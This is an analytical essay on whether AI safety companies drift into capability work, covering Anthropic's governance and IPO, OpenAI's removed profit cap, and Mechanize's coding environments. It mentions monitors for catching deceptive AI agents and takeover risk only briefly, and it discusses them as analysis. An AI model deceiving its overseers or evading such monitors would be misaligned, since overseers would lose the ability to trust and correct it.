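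Part of Mawby and Landes's case is that charities depend on a few funders and suffer if one loses interest, while a company can go to other investors. They point out that a start-up called Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in a single round, about as much as some of the largest safety funders give in a year. By Manifund's estimates, only Coefficient Giving gave more than that to AI safety in 2025. But Flapping Airplanes is trying to train capable models with much less data, which is capability work. Its funding shows that investors will pay for AI research, but gives very little evidence of whether they'll pay for safety.

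Mawby and Landes also argue that companies are better at distribution. A research paper only helps if engineers read it and act on it, but a manager can buy a product, and governments find it easier to require something that companies can already buy. Most AI runs outside the companies that build it, so there are many places to add a check. They compare this to card payments, where shops, payment processors and card networks can all catch fraud before it reaches the bank.

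Their most interesting argument is that revenue shows whether work is useful. A charity can survive for years by persuading grant-makers and fellow researchers that its theory is right, while a company whose work isn't useful finds out much sooner because customers stop paying. Mawby and Landes therefore call mission drift "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was a poor one. If the invented start-up's monitor looked for a kind of deception that real agents never show, its founders would be better off learning this from lost sales than never learning it.

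Revenue can show whether a safety tool is useful when the customer is the one who suffers from the problem. A bank whose chatbot leaks account details will notice, and will pay for a tool that stops it. But the bank has never experienced an AI takeover, and if one happened, it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Revenue from the bank can therefore show that a tool solves the bank's problem, but not that it makes a catastrophe less likely.

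Hobbhahn accepts roughly this condition. He thinks safety products are a good idea only where the work that customers reward also reduces extreme risks, and an actively bad idea elsewhere. He expects monitoring to meet the condition, because the AI systems that eventually automate research will probably resemble today's, so lessons from catching small deceptions should apply to large ones. He says nobody has yet verified this in practice.

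#### Charities that fail unseen

Mawby and Landes say that charities drift from their goals too, with researchers chasing publications at prestigious conferences, trying to please funders and building empires. They add that often nobody notices when this work is useless, whereas a company that can't sell anything goes bankrupt in public and others can learn from its failure.

They are right about bankruptcy, but drift usually looks different. The hypothetical start-up's revenue rises at every step, so the check meant to reveal failure indicates success.

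Mawby and Landes also concede that charities' failures are mostly benign, while companies can fail more spectacularly by gathering vast resources and misusing them. They don't think companies are inherently more likely to stray. Even if they're right, a company can still be by far the bigger risk. Suppose a charity and a company each have a 30% chance of straying, but the charity would waste $5 million and the company would bring transformative AI forward by several weeks.

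OpenAI, the best-known organisation that people accuse of drifting from its mission, is an awkward example for both critics and defenders of safety companies. Critics can say that it started as a charity and changed once it took investors' money, but defenders can reply that being a charity didn't prevent it from taking the money.

### Whether safety companies usually go wrong

A LessWrong commenter on BlueDot's essay objected that safety companies had a very bad record. The commenter argued that they "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse", so any new one should have to meet a very high standard.

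One of the essay's authors replied that they had often heard this but didn't know of enough examples to call it a pattern. They agreed that Anthropic was the strongest example, since it started explicitly as a safety company and now clearly speeds up frontier AI development. This reply seems slightly at odds with the essay's prediction that many start-ups with a strong safety purpose will drift into pure capability work or other, faster-growing markets. Perhaps the authors expect drift but haven't seen much of it yet.

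The author also cited an estimate that capability work gets about 250 times as much money as safety work, and concluded that finding something very good matters more than avoiding everything slightly bad. On that estimate, if every safety organisation switched to capability work, capability funding would rise by 0.4% and safety funding would fall to zero. So when an ordinary safety company drifts into capability work, the main loss is probably the safety work it stops doing, and the speedup it causes is small. This reasoning does not apply to a company that reaches the frontier.

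The seven companies below are a rough test of the commenter's charge. Each set out to make AI safer or has safety researchers among its founders. The list excludes Mechanize because its founders never presented it as a safety company. The last column is a judgement, and people at these companies might well dispute it.

| Company | Founding aim | Main business | Move towards capability work |
|---|---|---|---|
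| Anthropic | Study safety using the strongest models | Access to its Claude models | Large |
| Conjecture | Do alignment research and pay for it with products | Software built on language models | Some, from research towards AI products |
| Elicit | Help people reason better; it grew out of a non-profit, Ought | A research assistant | Small |
| Goodfire | Understand what goes on inside models | Interpretability tools and research | Some, since it also wants to guide how models learn |
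| Apollo Research | Test models for deception, as a non-profit | Tests, and monitors for AI agents | Small, since monitors make agents more useful |
| Gray Swan | Protect models from attack | Attack testing and protective filters | None obvious |
| Safe Superintelligence | Build a safe superintelligence and nothing else | No product planned before that | None, because it started there |

Only Anthropic is a clear case of drift. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, also works on capabilities, but it announced this on its first day. Someone who thinks this work is dangerous should object to the company's aim, which hasn't changed.

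One company in seven is weak evidence about the general rate. Even if someone had drawn the seven at random, the true share that drifts could plausibly be from under 1% to 58%. If Conjecture and Goodfire also count as having drifted, the figure rises to three in seven, with a range from 10% to 82%. The commenter's "almost inevitably" still looks too strong. If 90% of safety companies drifted, the chance that three or fewer of a random seven had done so would be about 0.3%.

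But these are companies that people in the community already talk about, so the sample leaves out those that quietly closed or became something else. They are also only about two to six years old, and those that haven't drifted yet may do so later. And a company can make things worse without doing any capability work, for example by giving a careless AI company a certificate it doesn't deserve.

Anthropic is also worth far more than the other six companies together and has surely affected AI's progress far more. So BlueDot's author could be right that most safety companies haven't gone wrong even if the commenter is right that their combined effect is bad. How one judges that combined effect depends almost entirely on what one thinks of Anthropic.

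### Anthropic's course

Dario Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI over disagreements about AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). They thought that making the strongest models safe required having such models to study. Building them costs a lot of money, so the founders had to sell something, and the need for profit was part of the plan from the start.

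Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and at first used it for safety research without releasing it. When Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, it wrote that it generally didn't publish capability research because it did not want to speed up AI progress. It said it was releasing Claude now that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

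Anthropic described its plans differently to investors. According to a fundraising document that leaked a month later, it planned to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest one then available. It also suggested in the document that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might get too far ahead for anyone to catch. The invented start-up, too, described itself differently to people worried about safety and to people with money.

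Some members of the community believed Anthropic had promised never to push the frontier. Its public statements didn't go that far, but several people remembered private conversations that did. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, whose largest version beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests, and people on LessWrong argued about whether Anthropic had broken a promise or had never made one. The argument would have been easy to settle if anyone had asked for a written promise that defined "the frontier".

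By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude led the market for language models sold to businesses, with a 32% share. Observer reports that investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March of that year and $350 billion in November.

#### The present position

Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi highlights two points from the filing. First, Anthropic won't slow its own progress to a safer pace unless the whole industry does, though it will let independent evaluators work inside the company regardless. Second, its core plan is to "close the loop" on self-improving AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

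In three and a half years, Anthropic has gone from not wanting to speed up AI progress to telling investors that its business depends on AI improving itself. A defender could say that the company's circumstances changed more than its values did. In 2022 very few companies could build such models, so holding one back might slow everyone down. Now many can, so if Anthropic held back, it would mostly be removing itself from the race. This argument is reasonable, but a company drifting from its values would also find it persuasive, and Anthropic is one of the reasons the race is so fast.

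Zvi also thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write these documents for investors, and lawyers check every line, so they are a better guide to what the company has told its new shareholders to expect than to what anyone there believes.

#### What its defenders credit it with

Anthropic's leaders say that safety and profit mostly go together. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises an interview in which Amodei said that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster also requires such models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company, in a filing, calls capability and safety at Anthropic "mutually reinforcing".

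Safety and profit are often compatible. For example, a model that lies about its work is both dangerous and bad for customers. They conflict when safety means releasing a model later or not at all, because no customer pays for that.

Defenders also point to how Anthropic has used its position. Early in 2026 the US Secretary of War demanded that it remove limits on how the military could use its models. Anthropic refused because it wanted to restrict their use in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The refusal put a $200 million contract at risk, and the department later labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

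This is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money on principle. The contract was worth only about 4% of its revenue for the first quarter of 2026, but the label put much more revenue at risk. The dispute was about how a customer could use the models, though, so it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would stop building stronger ones.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. It had sold about $81 billion of them, the largest stock-market listing on record, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its founders had tried to make sure that the new shareholders couldn't push the company towards profit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire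 The CEO?* describe five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | Up to 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
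| E | Staff other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The founders decide by majority how to vote their single Class F share. If they can't agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in Anthropic, which won't reduce their control. At the offer price, each held shares worth about $20 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion.

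The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. The main safeguard had been the trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

The trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who could. It is less clear how independent the trust is in practice. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that in early October one of the trust's four seats on the board was empty. That left its directors with three of the six votes, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties. Amodei could therefore have won a vote against the trust's directors because of the vacancy, even though the trust existed partly to check him.

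loops adds that the agreement governing the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't read its terms for dissolving it. Zvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may be excellent at spotting a badly run company, but none of them made their name studying how AI systems go wrong.

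KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that after most of the founders have left, the board will divide into three groups that face election in different years. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace the board. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

All this protects Anthropic's leaders from impatient shareholders, probably well, but the company still has to pay its bills. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $17 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. It has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it can easily pay what is due within the year, but the full $895 billion equals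 about 13 years of revenue.

Anthropic therefore has to grow a great deal, however well-meaning its shareholders are. If its founders decided next year that pausing was the right thing to do, nobody could outvote them, but the company would still have to pay most of its bills. The founders promised these payments while they were free to refuse, so the control structure did not prevent the promises. It also can't help if the founders gradually come to believe whatever suits the business, because it leaves the decisions to them.

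### OpenAI's profit cap

To limit the incentive to seek profit, OpenAI capped investors' returns when it created a company that could take their money (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

In the 2025 thread on net-positive start-ups, the commenter who proposed the billion-dollar option thought this cap had encouraged long shots. That would be a serious flaw, because people worry about AI companies precisely because they take long shots at enormous success.

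The cap does the opposite. Suppose a company can either earn its investors a guaranteed 50-fold return or take a gamble with a 10% chance of a 1,000-fold return and a 90% chance of nothing. If a return of *R* has probability *p* and the cap is *C*, investors expect *p* times the smaller of *R* and *C*.

| | Certain return | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 50 | 10% × 1,000 = 100 |
| Cap of 100 | 50 | 10% × 100 = 10 |

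Investors without a cap prefer the gamble, and investors with one prefer the certain return by five to one. Capped investors would take the gamble only if its chance of success was above 50%, compared with 5% for uncapped investors.

The commenter still has a point, because the cap doesn't affect returns below 100 times the investment. With or without it, a 10% chance of a hundredfold return has an expected return of 10 times the investment, twice that of a certain fivefold return. So the cap didn't encourage long shots, but investors could still favor ones that paid up to 100 times their investment.

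The cap also gave the non-profit an odd incentive. For each dollar invested, the certain 50-fold return would bring the non-profit nothing, because it's below the cap. The gamble would bring it an expected $90, from a 10% chance of the $900 above the cap. The non-profit was in charge, and it had more financial reason than anyone to prefer the gamble. OpenAI had a rule that only directors with no financial stake could vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, but this couldn't remove the non-profit's own interest in a huge success.

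#### How OpenAI removed it

The main weakness of OpenAI's profit cap was that the company could change it. OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it might update the structure as the world changed.

OpenAI's profit cap got stricter for a while. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a LessWrong note, says that OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each later investor, and that Altman described it in 2021 as "single digits now". In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would loosen the cap by raising it 20% a year from 2025. A commenter on *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* calculated that, at that rate, a cap of 100 would reach about 250 by 2030 and 1,540 by 2040.

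OpenAI didn't wait that long. In May 2025 Altman wrote that it would move to a normal structure in which everyone has stock. He said the cap had made sense when it looked as if one company might dominate, but not in a world with many great AI companies. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* found this unconvincing because investors reportedly objected to the cap. If competition had made enormous profits unlikely, the cap would cost them nothing and they'd have no reason to object.

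The change took effect on October 28, 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that all shareholders now own the same kind of stock, whose value grows with the company. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. It will get more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation no longer gains only from a huge success, but it still has a strong reason to want one.

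The cap lasted until about the time it would have started to limit investors' returns. The same commenter noted that if OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less in 2019, its first investors would have reached their cap at a valuation of $300 billion, roughly what the company was worth in spring 2025. The shares OpenAI issued in between would delay that somewhat.

Some of OpenAI's funding also depended on removing the cap. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the Japanese investor SoftBank had promised $30 billion but could have cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't change its structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked the plan, negotiated for nearly a year and helped keep the non-profit in control, but they allowed OpenAI to remove the cap.

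### Other safeguards

OpenAI's experience suggests asking of any safeguard whose agreement it would take to remove it, and whether those people would ever want to refuse.

Public benefit status is the easiest to get. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors have to weigh its public purpose and the people it affects as well as its shareholders' money. Anthropic and OpenAI both have this status, which makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors for turning down profit. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

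But being a public benefit corporation doesn't force a company's directors to turn down anything. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for neglecting its public purpose, and shareholders are the people least likely to object to high profits. A company can also give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI had done by May 2024. A founder of Fulcrum Research, a safety start-up, said that its early investors hadn't seemed to care about the status. That's encouraging for founders, but it also suggests that investors don't expect the status to cost them much.

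A trust or a controlling charity can do more because it can replace the board, but this only works if the people who run it are willing to oppose the company. When OpenAI changed its structure, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said one of the seven would leave the company's board within a year, but even with two directors who weren't on it, the Foundation would mostly be supervising itself. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the company, though they would do more good if the public could read the agreement that sets out who can overrule them.

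#### An option on everything above $1 billion

The same commenter's alternative, an option to buy the whole company for $1 billion, works like a profit cap with a much lower limit, and the lower limit matters. Suppose investors own all of a company that they funded with $100 million. They can sell it now for $500 million or take a 10% chance of making it worth $20 billion:

| Most the investors can receive | Sell now | Gamble |
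|---|---|---|
| No limit | $500m | $2bn |
| 100 times their investment, or $10bn | $500m | $1bn |
| $1bn, because of the option | $500m | $100m |

In this example, a cap of 100 leaves the gamble twice as attractive as selling, while the option makes the gamble five times worse. The commenter was wrong about what OpenAI's cap encouraged, but right that it was too high to discourage much.

The option creates a new problem because it gives the holder the company as well as the money. If a small safety start-up discovers something that makes it worth $20 billion, the holder can buy it for $1 billion and do what they like with it. A large AI company would want such an option. It would be safer to give the holder only a right to the money above $1 billion, with no say in how the company runs.

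Raising money would also get harder. New investors won't buy shares at a valuation of $1 billion if the shares can never be worth more. People who want safety companies to stay away from the frontier will see this as an advantage, since no company can train frontier models on so little money. But because of the limit, the founders, staff and investors will all want to buy the option back as soon as the company does well. A founder who wants the limit to last would have to give the option to someone who will refuse even a very generous offer, and write that refusal into the contract.

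## A worked case: Mechanize, 2025 to 2026

Safeguards against mission drift don't help with a company that never had a safety mission, such as Mechanize, whose launch set off the argument about net-positive start-ups. Mechanize announced on its first day that it wanted to automate all work, and it has kept to that aim. People in the AI safety community were angry anyway, largely because of where its founders had worked.

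### What the company did

On April 17, 2025, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) introduced a company that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for "the full automation of the economy". Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded the forecasting group Epoch AI, where Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett had been researchers. They thought AI models were still too unreliable, and too bad at long tasks, to do most jobs. In their RL environments, an agent would have to use a computer, finish long jobs with no clear definition of success, work with others and change its plans when interrupted. They estimated the market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earned by all the world's workers.

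Mechanize's backers included Nat Friedman, the former head of the code-hosting site GitHub, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In June 2025, Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* also named Jeff Dean, then at Google, as a backer. It reported that Mechanize was already working with leading AI companies but couldn't name them because of confidentiality agreements. Outsiders therefore can't tell which models its environments helped train.

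Within six weeks the founders had narrowed their plan to programming. Mechanize's May 30 essay, *How to fully automate software engineering*, argued that AI companies would soon run badly short of realistic RL environments. The founders' immediate goal was to end this shortage and "accelerate progress" towards a fully automated economy. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup to catch up* (2026) explains that they started with software because a computer can grade code. Each environment consists of an instruction, a working codebase and a grader that decides whether the agent followed the instruction. Mechanize says on its website that it sells these environments to AI companies and doesn't train models itself.

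凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, dates Mechanize's funding round to April 2026. Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million, so it sold less than 2% of the company. The next month it released a test that gives a coding agent 24 hours to write a program from scratch that runs Game Boy Advance games.

In August 2026 Business Insider reported that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, which had about 35 staff. Under the plan, Google would hire some of the staff and take a non-exclusive licence to the technology, while Mechanize would keep its technology and stay in business. Google did not buy the company, though press reports have called the deal anything from a poaching to an acquisition.

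Business Insider reported in September that Google had completed the deal. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind in August, and more than a dozen engineers had also moved there. Mechanize continues without its founding team, under a new chief executive, Guive Assadi. The final price is unclear because the $1.5 billion figure comes from people who knew about the talks while they were still under way.

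The people who moved from Mechanize to Google now mostly work on mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They used to supply companies that train frontier models and now help train one themselves.

### Why the founders thought this was good

Leong, a regular contributor to the EA Forum, called the company's turn to software engineering even more irresponsible than its original plan. Barnett defended the company in the same thread. He argued mainly that faster AI would bring large medical, technological and economic benefits to people alive today, and he didn't think it would predictably cause long-term harms big enough to outweigh them.

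Barnett also thought it unlikely that AI would speed up its own improvement until progress ran away, a scenario called a "software singularity". He saw programming mainly as a large and growing share of what companies pay office workers. But he said he would probably still favour the work even if he expected a software singularity.

Someone can hold Barnett's view without thinking AI is perfectly safe. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that transformative AI would prevent all those deaths, so that each year of delay means 60 million more deaths. If a year of preparation lowers the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by two percentage points, the made-up figure used earlier, it saves an expected 160 million lives, and delay is clearly better. The expected lives saved equal the lives lost to delay if preparation lowers the risk by 0.75 points. Someone who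 thinks a year of preparation lowers it by less than that, and who counts only deaths among people now alive, should want AI sooner.

Much of the disagreement between Barnett and his critics is about that figure, which nobody can measure. The rest is about how much to count future generations, which extinction would prevent from existing. People who give those generations a lot of weight would accept a long delay for a far smaller reduction in risk.

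The founders seem to have thought the risk was low. A forum commenter who had listened to three long podcasts with them was very confident that they rejected the usual arguments that AI will take over. Another commenter reported that one founder thought human-level AI was still 30 to 40 years away. If so, speeding up AI would seem more urgent to anyone who hopes to live to see it, and less likely to catch safety researchers unprepared. That forecast looks much too slow now that AI does a good part of AI research.

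Their answer to worries about unemployment was weaker. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports Besiroglu's view that wages would rise because people would be worth more in roles that AI can't perform, and that if wages did fall, people would still have rents, dividends and welfare payments. But if a company succeeds in automating every job, there will be no roles left that AI can't perform. A forum commenter added that once people's work is worth nothing, whoever controls the AI systems has more reason to take people's property than to trade with them.

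### Jaime Sevilla's own views

Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, stayed but supported what his former colleagues were doing. He wrote that on balance he favoured faster AI development so that people could benefit from it earlier. He wasn't very worried about a violent takeover by AI. He worried more about a few people gaining too much power and everyone else gradually losing their say.

A more personal remark upset people most. Sevilla said he selfishly cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that for some older relatives it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or 20. He also said he wouldn't wait 100 years to cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by then, but he would seriously consider waiting if it cut the risk a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut would bring the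 risk to 0.15%, less than one percentage point below the 1% he had turned down, so he probably wasn't calculating very carefully. He added that he didn't think anyone faced such a choice.

Some members replied that effective altruists are supposed to count everyone's welfare equally. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member, couldn't recall anyone in the movement asking people to care about strangers as much as their own families. Someone else compared Sevilla to a politician, who may favour their own mother at home but not when voting on a law.

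The best reply to that comparison was that nothing Epoch did could help only Sevilla's relatives. If AI arrived sooner and went well, it would help all the old people then alive, so he was favouring present people over future ones, as many effective altruists do. This seems mostly right. But as the critic pointed out, people over about 50 have more to gain from faster AI progress than children do, so thinking mainly of elderly relatives could still bias someone's judgement.

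Sevilla's frankness probably hurt him more than a vaguer statement would have. Many people who want to slow AI down are also thinking of their children, and nobody accuses them of a conflict of interest.

### Whether it was one of the dangerous few

Habryka's short list of harmful ventures consists of bets on creating very powerful AI and on using AI to speed up AI research. In April 2025 it wasn't obvious that Mechanize belonged on the list. The founders were explicitly betting on automating ordinary jobs rather than on "geniuses in a data center", the phrase Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses for very powerful AI. One of the company's investors said on the EA Forum that the geniuses were far more worrying than economically useful AI.

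That distinction is real, but it was hard to maintain once the founders turned to programming. AI research consists largely of writing and running software, and Mechanize's customers were the companies that do the most of this research. Someone replied to the investor that better RL environments would also help build the geniuses.

Barnett's doubts about a software singularity are not a reason to take the company off the list either, because AI agents can make research much faster without setting off a runaway process. METR and nostalgebraist disagree about whether AI agents or more reinforcement learning sped up progress at Anthropic, but Mechanize was working on both. Its environments use reinforcement learning to teach agents to write software.

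### How much it could speed AI up

In 2025 one forum commenter found it strange that people treated Mechanize as having a realistic chance of speeding up AI by more than a negligible amount. Start-ups often announce wild ambitions and usually fail to achieve them, and much bigger companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, were already trying to automate work. Such doubt was a sensible starting point for judging a new company with three founders and no product.

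The table applies the earlier calculation for a supplier to the whole field, with invented figures for the 16 months from the launch to the talks with Google:

| | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the whole field's pace | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Part that nobody else would have supplied | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Acceleration | 35 minutes | 1 day | 7 days |

At two percentage points of risk per year, speeding up AI by even the low guess of 35 minutes means about 11,000 expected deaths, and speeding it up by a day means about 440,000. On an assumption generous to Barnett, AI arriving a day earlier also saves about 160,000 lives. So even if the commenter is right that Mechanize would barely change the date, the conclusion that it didn't matter could be wrong.

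The founders addressed replaceability themselves in October 2025, in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that somebody will inevitably build agents that fully replace workers, because such agents are much more useful than tools that only assist workers. In their view, people can choose only whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the idea that technology determines the future so completely. Drago, who co-founded the start-up Workshop Labs, thinks people can still influence which technologies come first. This matters for safety because a method of controlling AI agents is more useful if it arrives before the agents do.

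Even if full automation is inevitable, its date can still change, and the founders themselves think hastening it is possible and good. Their argument that automation is inevitable is therefore no reason to think Mechanize has no effect, and a critic can accept that whole argument and still want more time before full automation arrives.

It's harder to say how much of the work others would have done. AI companies build RL environments themselves, and other start-ups sell them, so a founder could defend a guess that others would have done 90% or more of it. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of Google in programming by 2026. If they got there without Mechanize, its products were easy to replace, but if they were among its secret customers, it may have contributed a lot.

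### What Google's offer shows

The talks with Google are decent evidence against the commenter's expectation that Mechanize would fail, as most start-ups do. Sixteen months after Mechanize launched, Google wanted its people and technology enough to discuss paying three times the start-up's April valuation. The low guess in the table looks less plausible than it did in 2025.

But the price doesn't measure how much the deal sped up AI, because Google would have paid for the benefit to itself. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines, and that three DeepMind engineers blamed the company for not prioritizing programming. Suppose Google thought that catching up would win it $10 billion of business from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Mechanize's staff would raise its chance of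 doing so by 15 percentage points. The staff would then be worth $1.5 billion to Google even if the best model in the world got no better. A stronger Google would also push its rivals to move faster, but nobody can infer the size of that effect from the price.

Prices in such deals vary widely. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google agreed to pay roughly $100 million to license another start-up's technology and hire more than 20 of its researchers, or at most $5 million each. If Google paid $1.5 billion for Mechanize's licence and 15 people, that is $100 million each. The difference probably doesn't mean that each of Mechanize's people speeds up AI 20 times as much. Google may have been more desperate in August than in May. It also presumably paid something to avoid the antitrust review that a full purchase would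 bring.

The deal may have reduced Mechanize's effect on the field as a whole, since Google has good reason to keep its new employees' best methods to itself. But Mechanize still exists, its licence to Google isn't exclusive, and the people who moved to Google now have far more computing power. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

The company's own fundraising matters much less, because its $9.1 million was about 1/22,000 of the venture money that went into AI in 2025. If other forecasters conclude from the deal that they could be worth $100 million each, that would probably matter more.

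### What the critics accused the founders of

When the company launched, Holly Elmore, who runs the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, told Besiroglu, "You are a traitor." According to Dyos, others questioned Epoch's integrity. Much of the criticism mixed up three complaints that each need different evidence: that the founders were wrong about AI, that they had let money sway them, and that they had broken an obligation to funders and colleagues.

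#### Being wrong about AI

If Mechanize brings a catastrophe closer, the harm doesn't depend on who founded it or what they believed. One forum commenter suspected that most of the talk of betrayal was really about this harm, because people would have been much less angry at forecasters who left Epoch to campaign for slower AI. The commenter is probably right about many critics, though not all.

It is also the strongest of the complaints, because it doesn't require anyone to guess at motives and the founders' views on timing look worse now than when they stated them. But that only shows they were mistaken. Barnett had argued for his views on the EA Forum for years, in more detail than most of his opponents, and had heard the usual objections many times. When one commenter asked what concerns people thought the founders had failed to consider, nobody offered much beyond a plea for caution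 when the stakes are so high.

That plea is somewhat persuasive, however. Leong compared the company to someone picking up pennies in front of a steamroller. Someone who thinks a software singularity is unlikely, but not extremely unlikely, still has to explain why the risk is worth taking when AI is already advancing so fast.

#### Being swayed by money

Several critics thought the founders only wanted to make money from the AI boom. The best evidence against this is that they had doubted the case for AI risk well before they had a company to defend. But one LessWrong commenter who looked up an old comment by Barnett thought his predictions had stayed much the same, while his view of what to do about them had become noticeably more favourable to AI. That is one reader's impression of a single comment, and Barnett may have changed his mind for honest reasons.

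Money can also affect how people act on beliefs they already hold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought it unfair to call greed the main motive. But he doubted that Mechanize was the best way to do good, even for someone who shared the founders' views. He thought they could probably have found something with more influence, and should have given some weight to cooperating with people who disagreed. If he's right, altruism doesn't fully explain why the founders chose this company, and profit is an obvious candidate for the rest.

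Another participant in the thread saw a wider problem in how easily optimists about AI can find profitable work that depends on their staying optimistic. The founders' shares gave them a strong financial reason not to become more worried after 2025. This is a reason to trust their later essays on AI risk somewhat less than their earlier ones, though it doesn't show that they were biased when they started.

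#### Breaking an obligation

Open Philanthropy funded Epoch, where Mechanize's founders had worked. It did not fund Mechanize, though people sometimes say it did, and it isn't among the investors the founders named. A LessWrong commenter who had suggested that it funded Mechanize withdrew the claim when challenged, and said only that some of the money for Epoch had probably supported early work on the start-up through the founders' salaries.

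Even that is hard to show. The commenter had seen a tweet claiming that the founders worked on something very close to Mechanize while at Epoch, but could find no direct evidence of it. The commenter did find an essay from the founders' time at Epoch, arguing that most of AI's value would come from broad automation. That is the idea behind the company, but publishing such ideas was part of their job. According to Dyos, Barnett had already left Epoch by the launch, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay for another month or so. So Epoch was probably paying two of the founders for a few weeks after they announced the company, which isn't unusual for people working out their notice.

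A commenter in Leong's thread said Open Philanthropy's grants to Epoch totaled $9 million. The funder got the research it paid for, and people worried about AI used it. Sevilla pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read warnings about how fast AI might advance, both relied heavily on Epoch's work. Nobody in these discussions cited a grant condition or any other specific promise that the founders had broken.

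Epoch was also easy to mistake for a safety organisation. It raised money on the EA Forum in early 2023 and advertised jobs there as late as December 2024, and its main funder was known for trying to prevent an AI catastrophe. But a commenter who checked those posts found no specific mention of the AI safety community. On its website, Epoch said it would "scrutinize the driving forces behind AI" and forecast their effects on the economy and society, which an accelerationist could also do. Sevilla said he had co-founded Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and had grown more sceptical of the risks as he learned more.

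That change of mind is a fairer reason to question Epoch than Mechanize. In February 2023, Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025. One commenter asked whether donors would have paid so far ahead if they had known Epoch's views would shift, and whether an organisation in that position should offer to return unspent money. The commenter didn't claim that Epoch owed anyone a refund, and noted that the donors had a good chance of getting the research they paid for either way.

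Critics also suspected that Mechanize had used Epoch's benchmarks, which are sets of test problems for AI. The person who announced the launch on the EA Forum presumed it had, and Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have had to pay for them. Neither offered evidence, and none seems to have appeared since. Mechanize's known products are programming tasks with automatic graders, which its staff could have built without anything from Epoch.

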